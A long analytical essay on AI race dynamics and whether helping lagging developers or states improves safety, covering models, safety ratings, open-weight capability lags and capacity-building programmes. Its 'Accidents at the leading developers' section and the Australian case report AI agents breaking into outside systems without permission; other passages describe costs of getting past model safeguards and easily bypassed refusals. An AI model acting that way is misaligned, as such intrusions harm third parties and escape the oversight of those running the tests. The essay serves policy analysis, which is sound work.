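In the three-developer example, the last developer could help most by giving up. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leading state could get a rival to give up by sharing technology. In their model, two states do research, and each discovery brings benefits but may also lead to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research by either state can also cause accidents that harm both.

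Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing any research, and the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first. With only one state doing research, the expected number of accidents is half that of a race. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

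Whether the leader and the laggard both accept the deal depends on the gap between them. In one example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because its chance of winning is too good to give up. At three or more, the leader keeps its discoveries to itself because it has too little to fear. If losing the race were only a quarter as bad, the leader would refuse at every gap. However, if small advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, in some cases without any help.

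Paying the laggard to stay out can fail where sharing technology works. While the laggard does no research, the leader gets further ahead, until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to return to the race. In other cases, only money works. For some parameter values, the technology deal holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, because another accident would be costly and might reveal the research.

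Stafford and Trager illustrate the deal with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. Several countries that were close to being able to build a bomb refused to sign without that help. The evidence on whether the arrangement worked is mixed. Some studies find that states that received civilian assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, but one of them also finds that joining the treaty made states less likely to start a weapons programme.

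The model assumes that technology the leader has already tested carries no risk in the laggard's hands. That may be reasonable for accidents but is doubtful for misuse, since a tested system can still help an attacker. The model also leaves out investment in safety, so it applies to help given in return for restraint, not help to meet a standard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable, or not very hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Giving such a laggard technology that closed the gap could therefore lead to the deployment the donor wanted to prevent.

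### When the leaders' speed sets the risk

In two models from 2026, the weakest developer may not be the main problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of a shared level of safety, such as the state of alignment research, so a laggard's carelessness has no effect on it. If the leader is 3 units ahead and safety advances by half a unit a month, the leader has to pause for six months to remove the risk. Faster research that raised the rate to 0.75 units a month would shorten the pause to four months.

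Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes it easier for two firms to sustain mutual restraint, though it doesn't rule out a race. In their model, a donor should fund public safety research by whoever is best at it. The laggard still matters as a competitor, because the leader may fear being overtaken while it waits. Restraint is harder when rivals see each other's latest systems only after a delay. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Funding ways to check what each developer is doing could then achieve more than helping the weaker one with its safeguards.

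*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical developers, any of which can cause a catastrophe that ruins them all. In its illustrative scenario, racing carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Requiring every developer to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk to 53.6 per cent, while a common limit on research speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent. If only one developer slows to that limit, its rivals slow only part of the way and much of the benefit is lost.

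The 75 per cent figure is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate. The large benefit of going slowly depends on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up over time, with each year of research at the normal rate cutting the later danger by almost two thirds. Without this learning, delay could increase the risk by exposing the world to dangerous systems for longer. Because the three developers are identical, the comparison can't show how much a donor would gain by helping an unusually careless one.

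Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every advance in capability at once. Closing the gap makes the winner less safe in the Armstrong model because a firm can still get ahead by cutting safety, whereas nobody can get ahead under complete and immediate sharing. Partial help for one laggard is closer to the Armstrong model. Gan notes that real developers publish late and keep some of their research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

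## Evidence on lagging AI developers: safety gaps and the transfer of safety methods

The race models treat each developer's safety as a single known number. The closest real measures are ratings of developers' practices and tests of their safeguards, and a developer can lag on one measure but not another.

### Ratings and tests

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release and whether employees can safely report concerns. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then used it to grade the companies in each subject area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The overall score is an average on the American scale, where 4 is an A, 2 is a C and 0 is an F.

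| Developer | Overall score | Published safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | F | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | D− | F | F |
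| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | F | F | F |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people. The gap between the best and worst companies is wide, though even the best gets only a C+. Of the three failing companies, one is American, one Chinese and one European.

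These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey, and the Institute could not independently check what the other five told it. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing may get much the same grade as one that doesn't test. The information-sharing grade also depends partly on whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the Institute had organised.

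A more direct approach is to attack the safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four closed models, which users can reach only through services the developer controls. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no general way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. Getting past those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less.

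xAI's result fits its rating, but Google DeepMind ranks third in the Index and has the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. Part of the difference may be age, since Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Still, like the Joint External Evaluation, the Index mostly records whether certain procedures exist, not how well they work under pressure.

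Standard safety tests can also make models look safer than they are. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compares seven American and Chinese models, including two that generate images. On standard tests, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 91.6 per cent of the time on average and Gemini 3 Pro 88.1 per cent, according to the project's summary page, *A Safety Report*. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored only 45 per cent on a test of social bias. All the language models did much worse when testers tried to defeat their safeguards.

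### How far open-weight models lag

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. Several of the strongest come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The capability lag of open-weight models is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives several estimates in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

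| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, tests in 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI estimates the general gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. From January 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the frontier, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI tested hacking ability with 70 short tasks and a few simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

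The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions. It rated GLM-5.2 equal to a model six months older in general ability and equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking.

The estimates don't show a steady trend, because they compare different models and abilities. AISI also found its short lag before any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. It warned that later open-weight models might not match those jumps as quickly.

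Attackers can switch to any unguarded model that is capable enough, so the lag limits how long the leading developers' safeguards can keep a dangerous ability from them. If closed models acquire the ability in February and an unguarded open-weight model matches them in June, better safeguards on the closed models will do little to stop attackers from using it after that. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

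The strongest open-weight models seem to have few effective safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests involving hacking or potentially dangerous biology, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. According to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not block hacking requests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers easily got around these refusals.

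Open-weight models are also cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For misuse, then, everyone's protection seems to be limited by the safeguards of the lagging developers.

### Accidents at the leading developers

The best-known cases of AI agents acting on outside systems without permission involved leading developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

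The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also noted an incident of "agentic behaviors without permission" at Alibaba Cloud, which they thought the company had handled properly. The lower-rated developers have otherwise reported few such incidents, but that is weak evidence that their agents are safer. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more accidents, just as a country with good laboratories will detect more outbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI also score higher for information sharing (B+ and B−) than DeepSeek and Mistral (both D−).

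The leaders may nevertheless be more dangerous in this respect, because they have the most capable agents and use them before anyone else does. Even a careful developer may cause more harm than a careless one if only the careful developer's agents can break into a well-defended company. OpenAI told the Institute that its staff had used the model widely before outsiders finished their safety tests. Earlier outside testing might reduce that risk, but giving safety methods to Z.ai or Mistral would not.

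The Hugging Face attack also shows why a laggard's open model can be useful. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more technical staff to run such a defence than most hospitals do.

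### How safety methods have spread

Some safety methods spread without any donor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones, began partly as safety research. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published an early version in 2017. Nearly every chatbot developer, including the lagging ones, now uses RLHF or something like it.

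In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The training also reduced toxic answers somewhat, but developers had a good commercial reason to adopt it even without that safety benefit.

Safety frameworks have spread less widely. Anthropic published the first well-known one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Another 13 developers promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 to publish theirs by a summit in France in February 2025 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). By mid-2026, only five of the nine companies in the Index had one. Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. Reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding"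 because nobody at the company clearly has the authority to enforce them.

Weaker commitments can spread too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors had made no such promise. Matching the laggard makes sense on Anarchia, but AI developers have less justification for it, because a leader that keeps its promise still prevents accidents with its own systems.

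Governments and companies also share tools. AISI offers Inspect and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Moonshot, both free software for testing models. Bucknall and colleagues note that government institutes from several countries used the two tools in a joint trial. Mistral, which came last in the Index, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images for content a user wants to block. Mistral claims that Shieldstral works as well as models seven times larger. A developer with poor safety practices can therefore still supply a useful method to others, but it is unknown how many developers have adopted Shieldstral or become safer by using any of these tools.

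Companies can also test each other's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes. Each company learned something about its blind spots, but one round of tests isn't enough to tell whether either company made its later models safer as a result.

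FAR.AI came closer to measuring that. It tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as incitement to violence, and told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic its findings. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions of their models then made such attempts far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that new GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, but that Gemini 3 Pro had got worse.

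This is the best evidence that information about a weakness can lead developers to fix it. It is limited because no comparable developers went without the information, and the companies might have made the changes anyway. Gemini's decline suggests that developers may need to repeat the test on every new model. All three recipients were leading developers with staff who could act on the results.

The Frontier Model Forum has the same limitation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. None of the five lowest-rated companies in the Index was a member at the time. The members share much of this information confidentially, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning from one company has prevented harm at another.

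Z.ai has adopted at least one practice associated with the leading AI developers, restricting access to a model with strong hacking abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it held back the weights for two weeks while vetted partners evaluated the model's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their restrictions in place longer, requiring registration for their most capable hacking models for as long as they offer them.

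Z.ai seems to have waited without being paid to, so it was somewhat willing to delay. But its two-week delay gave defenders little time. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more unusual commitment "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

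Under the promise, the lagging developer would help the leader. In the three-developer example, the largest gain came when the last developer gave up, and the charter goes further by adding that developer's staff and resources to the leading project. If only the winner can cause a disaster, quitting and helping the leader could be more valuable than making the lagging developer's system safer. But the help would make matters worse if the leading project used it to go faster and was less careful than it appeared.

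OpenAI has never publicly invoked its promise to assist a rival, so the promise provides no evidence of how such assistance would work. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements and would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, but Euronews (2026) reports that a set of principles the company published in April 2026 does not repeat the commitment.

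### What geopolitical rivals could share

An American company that helped a Chinese developer would face risks beyond losing customers. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in joint safety research between rival states. It could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a malicious partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

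Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of cooperation and judge that shared protocols and methods for verifying claims are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. If two countries agree to limit the computing power they use to train a model, a method for checking that each has kept to the limit needn't reveal how to build a better model. Inspectors could still learn about a data centre's hardware or security, so the countries would have to agree in advance on exactly what inspectors could see. Bucknall and colleagues compare such an agreement to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. Developing the verification method publicly, with rewards for finding flaws, would make it harder to hide a back door in it.

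Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights from theft. Rivals can write them largely from what they both already know. The main danger is that countries and companies may push for standards that favour their own industries.

Infrastructure is harder to share because most of it has other uses. A rival can use computers meant for safety research to train a more capable model. Compute subsidies in the race model have the same problem, although a foreign government has more reason to worry about the rival's gain. Testing tools such as Inspect are less sensitive, but testing whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon may require knowledge that governments keep secret.

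This last judgement differs from that of Blomquist and colleagues, who count tests among the safety work that developers can most easily separate from capabilities. The two papers are compatible, because a test may do nothing to improve a rival's model and still reveal a secret about weapons. A donor therefore has to check for both risks before sharing a test. A general test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would probably pass both checks, but a detailed test of knowledge about pathogens might reveal something useful for making weapons.

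Bucknall and colleagues rely on argument and historical examples, and chose not to assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. The two areas they favour would help rivals trust each other's promises but do little to improve GLM-5.2's safeguards. Existing contacts between researchers could make more ambitious work possible. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-authors. If Ding is right that sharing complex safety technology requires trust between scientists, these relationships are worth keeping even when the two governments have little contact.

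### Objections to helping laggards

RLHF is a safety method that also makes a better product, so a donor that shared it with a rival in 2020 would have given up a large commercial advantage. But methods that help sell a product usually spread without a donor. Assistance makes more sense for measures that cost money or put off some customers, such as investigating suspicious accounts or protecting weights from theft. These measures are also less likely to help the recipient compete, though it could still spend any money it saves on capabilities.

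A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. The developer also can't monitor or withdraw private copies. Better refusal training at Z.ai would therefore mainly protect the service that Z.ai runs.

Filtering a model's training data can create a safeguard that is hard to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts about dangerous biology. It was then much harder to teach the model the subject than to teach it to models with ordinary safeguards, and the model's other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. The model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

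Filtering may also work less well for hacking, because writing good software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it. For the most dangerous abilities, the only reliable way to help may be to persuade the developer to delay releasing the weights or to withhold them. Either choice has drawbacks, since AISI and others use open weights for safety research, and many firms want a model they can run without sending their data to anyone.

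Unwilling developers are a more serious problem for the proposal. According to Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. A company that can afford this can afford a safety team, yet the Index's reviewers saw no evidence that xAI has a substantial one. Z.ai has much less computing power, but writing a safety framework would cost it very little. The reviewers criticised Z.ai for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance.

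Legal pressure may do more than assistance to change such companies' minds. The five published frameworks became more complete as American and European legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the deadlines mattered, although the companies were also building more dangerous models, which could also explain the change. Mistral still had no framework, even though it is based in France and the European rules were approaching. Public comparisons may also help, but a bad score could benefit a developer whose customers want a model that never refuses.

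Assistance may still work with a developer that is partly willing. Z.ai answered the Institute's survey and delayed releasing its weights, so it might accept outside testers or a longer delay if someone made these cheaper. Payment would have to depend on something outsiders could check, such as the release date or the results of an agreed test. Otherwise Z.ai could be paid for the two weeks it would have waited anyway.

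Competition law limits what companies can agree among themselves. Telling a rival how attackers get past its safeguards is probably legal, since American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. An agreement to delay new models looks more like a cartel restricting supply, whatever its purpose, and OpenAI's promise to stop competing could raise the same problem. Governments could approve such agreements in advance or impose a delay themselves.

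Export rules mainly affect help across borders, but under American law, giving a foreign engineer in the United States access to controlled technology can also count as an export. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the American government used an export-control directive to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A programme that depended on a Chinese company's access to an American model could end just as suddenly.

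Published research is generally exempt from these rules, so open publication is the simplest way to help a lagging foreign developer. Attackers can read it too, so developers have good reason to publish how a safeguard works without disclosing attacks that still defeat it.

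## Evidence on states: capacity to test, regulate and secure AI systems

A developer that turns down help with its safeguards may still have to obey the government of the country where it operates. But a government can only make a developer safer if it can find out what is wrong and do something about it. To be a sound link, a country might need up to five abilities:

- testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards
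- investigating incidents and telling other countries what happened
- enforcing its rules, if necessary by stopping a release
- protecting data centres and model weights from thieves
- protecting hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure from attacks that use AI

Which of these capacities a country needs depends on what it hosts. If a country has no advanced AI developer, its inability to inspect one doesn't endanger its neighbours. According to figures from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. So for now, the two countries whose testing and enforcement matter most to others also have the most resources for the job.

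Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that using a finished model takes much less computing power than building one. They think people in many countries will probably get hold of systems that could do serious harm. If a criminal group strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and runs it in a country whose police can't investigate such crimes, the victims may be in any country.

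Countries that only store advanced models can also be weak links. Suppose a developer keeps copies of a model in data centres in five countries. Each year, thieves have a 1 per cent chance of stealing the model in each of four countries and a 10 per cent chance in the fifth. If the thefts are independent, we get the following results.

| Change | Yearly chance that someone steals the model |
|---|---|
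| None | 13.5% |
| Halve the risk in each of the four secure countries | 11.8% |
| Halve the risk in the fifth country | 8.7% |
| Keep no copy in the fifth country | 3.9% |

Helping the fifth country does more good than improving the other four, as the weakest-link argument suggests. But removing the copy does even more good, and is probably cheaper for the developer. The fifth country would then lose a data centre's business, so it has more reason than the developer to want the security improvements.

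Protecting infrastructure mostly benefits the country that does it, although others suffer if an attack closes a port or a bank they use. Protecting it may also not require helping a weak country. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Better defences might have kept the agent out, but the danger came from a leading developer in another rich country. Australian investigators would presumably also need OpenAI's records to find out why the agent did it, and training would not give them a right to see those.

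### How prepared governments are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) probably has the most detailed comparison of countries' abilities. Its writing group, which was mainly Chinese with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, judged 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. The table shows how many countries had reasonably stable arrangements for eight of the indicators.

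| Ability | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international work on standards and testing | 14 |
| Disclosure of information and safety commitments | 10 |
| Organisation, resources and willingness to govern | 7 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 |
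| Registering AI systems, auditing their activity and detecting anomalies | 6 |

Nearly half of the countries had such arrangements for safety research, but fewer than 40 per cent had them for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and about a fifth had them for controlling how developers deploy AI. High-income countries did better overall. The aviation audits found a similar pattern, with higher scores for laws than for supervising airlines.

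These results reflect published arrangements more than performance. A country may score well with an impressive plan and no staff, or badly because it tests models in secret. The World Internet Conference warns against reading the results as a ranking, and the 24 countries aren't a representative sample. None of the 22 indicators specifically covers protecting model weights from theft, although weak protection is one way a country could endanger others. A single indicator also combines resources, willingness to govern and the ability to carry out policy, so a donor can't tell from it whether a country that fails needs money, training or a stronger reason to govern AI.

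A law that requires developers to report incidents may achieve little if it doesn't specify who must receive the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens to a developer that doesn't send it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares reporting laws on these four points. It makes a similar comparison of requirements to evaluate models, which differ in where they appear in the law and in whether a bad result has any consequence. If a regulator has to read a developer's test results but can't act on them, training its staff will mostly help them understand problems they can't fix.

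The same comparison shows why countries can't simply copy each other's rules. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only absolute bans to prohibit uses of AI, while other jurisdictions allow some uses under conditions. An international agreement written in one form will need adapting to fit laws written in the other. Capacity building therefore includes legal drafting, which is cheap compared with a data centre but needs people who know the recipient's legal system.

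### What the UN, China and others offer

Most of the UN's work on AI has so far consisted of assessments, meetings and requests. The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on capacity building, and the Secretary-General reported on voluntary ways to pay for it, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Qazinform's *UN approves Tajikistan’s landmark initiative to secure AI future* describes a more recent resolution that invites UN agencies to support countries' capacity-building programmes and creates an international day of safe AI on 31 August.

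In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 scientists assess what researchers know about AI's opportunities and risks, and they published a preliminary report in July 2026. A government without its own experts can use the Panel's work for free, and one good assessment can serve every country. But reading an assessment doesn't enable a government to find dangerous capabilities in a new model.

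The Dialogue is a yearly meeting, open to all governments, that aims to shape future rules rather than negotiate a binding treaty. Representatives of 170 countries attended the first one, in Geneva in July 2026 (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The next will be in New York in 2027.

Money for weaker countries is less certain. Guterres has called for a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries build infrastructure and capacity. Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, said in July that it was too early to discuss figures, according to Donmez. The fund was still a proposal when dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) described it in September. If contributions are voluntary, the fund will face the free riding among donors that Sandler describes. A UN-backed network for AI capacity building did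 launch in Geneva in July, according to Fudan University in Shanghai, whose president attended the ceremony.

China has made a more specific offer. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If 130 countries shared these 1,000 places a year equally, each would get seven or eight annually. This might be enough to staff a small testing team within a few years, if the courses taught testing and the graduates went to work for the government.

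China also hosts the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the founding members signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. The agreement aims for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. These aims are so broad that the organisation could spend its time on safety tests or on selling Chinese AI abroad.

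A network of government institutes, including the British AISI, is the closest thing to a programme for safety testing. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members jointly tested AI agents in 2025, and in February 2026 the network published areas of agreement on how to run automated tests. A weaker institute can learn a lot by running the same test as a stronger one and comparing the results, but it still needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

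Ministers and officials described other plans in New Delhi during the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the panel:

- Sangbu Kim, a vice-president of the World Bank, said that developing countries need help early, so that they can build safety into AI systems before using them widely. He suggested red-team exercises with large technology companies.
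- Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wanted a common system for reporting incidents. The OECD also collects free testing tools in an online catalogue.
- Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, presented the ASEAN AI Safety Network, through which south-east Asian countries build national capacity and coordinate with each other. He warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them.

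Kim's exercises would give officials practice, and the nuclear cases suggest that practice is important for complex technology. Deo's warning applies to all these programmes, because no foreign donor can create the agency.

### Help with using AI and help with making it safe

A programme called "AI capacity building" may have little to do with safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes help with gaining access to AI, through education, infrastructure and support for local companies, from help with implementing safety standards. It describes early work on setting standards at the time, but little support for implementing them.

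Judging by its stated purpose, the proposed Global Fund would mainly help with using AI, as would most of the plans that philanthropists and officials discussed in New York in September 2026. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) summarises a white paper from that meeting, which lists five things donors could pay for: datasets in local languages, shared infrastructure, technical skills, local companies and independent evaluation. Only independent evaluation is clearly a form of testing. The institutes' network and the ASEAN network are mainly for safety, while China's training places, the new Shanghai organisation, the UN network and the World Bank's work could support either AI use or safety.

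A reliable estimate of how the money is divided would require budgets broken down by purpose, which these descriptions lack. A fund that pays for hardware will probably spend most of its money on using AI, because hardware is expensive. Suppose a donor gives a country 1,000 AI chips at $30,000 each and pays ten safety testers $100,000 a year for five years. The testers get $5 million out of $35 million, or one seventh. That could still pay for as much safety work as the country can use.

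Computing costs needn't be a serious obstacle to basic testing. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a thousand such tests would cost $46,000, less than half of one tester's salary in the example. Skilled staff, secret knowledge about weapons and early access to closed models are much harder to buy. A donor that already has these could help more by lending people and running joint tests than by sending chips.

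Use and safety overlap. Gulf News cites a Gates Foundation report that found error rates in leading speech-recognition systems below 6 per cent for English but above 60 per cent for Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours. A clinic that relied on such a system for Yoruba-speaking patients would be dangerous, and better language data would make it safer. But the patients would get nearly all of the benefit, and people in the donor country would be no safer. The good reasons to pay for such data are therefore the ordinary reasons for aid.

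Helping a country use AI could also create a weak link. If it gains new data centres but cannot secure them, thieves have more to steal. Ho and colleagues mention the same difficulty for an institution that spreads advanced AI, because many of the systems would also have harmful uses. A sensible donor would pay for security as well as computers.

The numbers announced for these programmes, such as 5,000 training places and 170 countries at a meeting, measure participation. An evaluation would have to measure what recipients can do afterwards. For example, a donor could give the same deliberately flawed model to institutes that had received training and to similar ones still waiting for it, and count the flaws each found. It could also simulate an incident and measure how quickly a government warned its neighbours. Both tests would cost little compared with the programmes, and would be better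 evidence than another self-assessment, given how poorly the Joint External Evaluation's scores predicted deaths from COVID-19.

### Certifying countries

Training doesn't make a government that prefers lax rules adopt stricter ones. Trager and colleagues propose giving such governments a reason to do so by creating an International AI Organization that certifies countries. It would assess whether a country's oversight meets minimum international standards, as the FAA does in aviation, rather than assess each developer.

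Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips and other inputs. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification, so that members don't leave enforcement to each other.

Suppose each of ten certified countries gains 5 a year from AI trade with an uncertified country, and 40 from AI trade with the other nine. If enforcing a ban on trade with the uncertified country is voluntary, each would prefer to keep trading and leave enforcement to the others. Under the proposed rule, a country that keeps trading loses its certification and therefore the 40, so it enforces the ban. This removes the usual need for countries to coordinate enforcement, since they could avoid enforcing the ban only by acting together.

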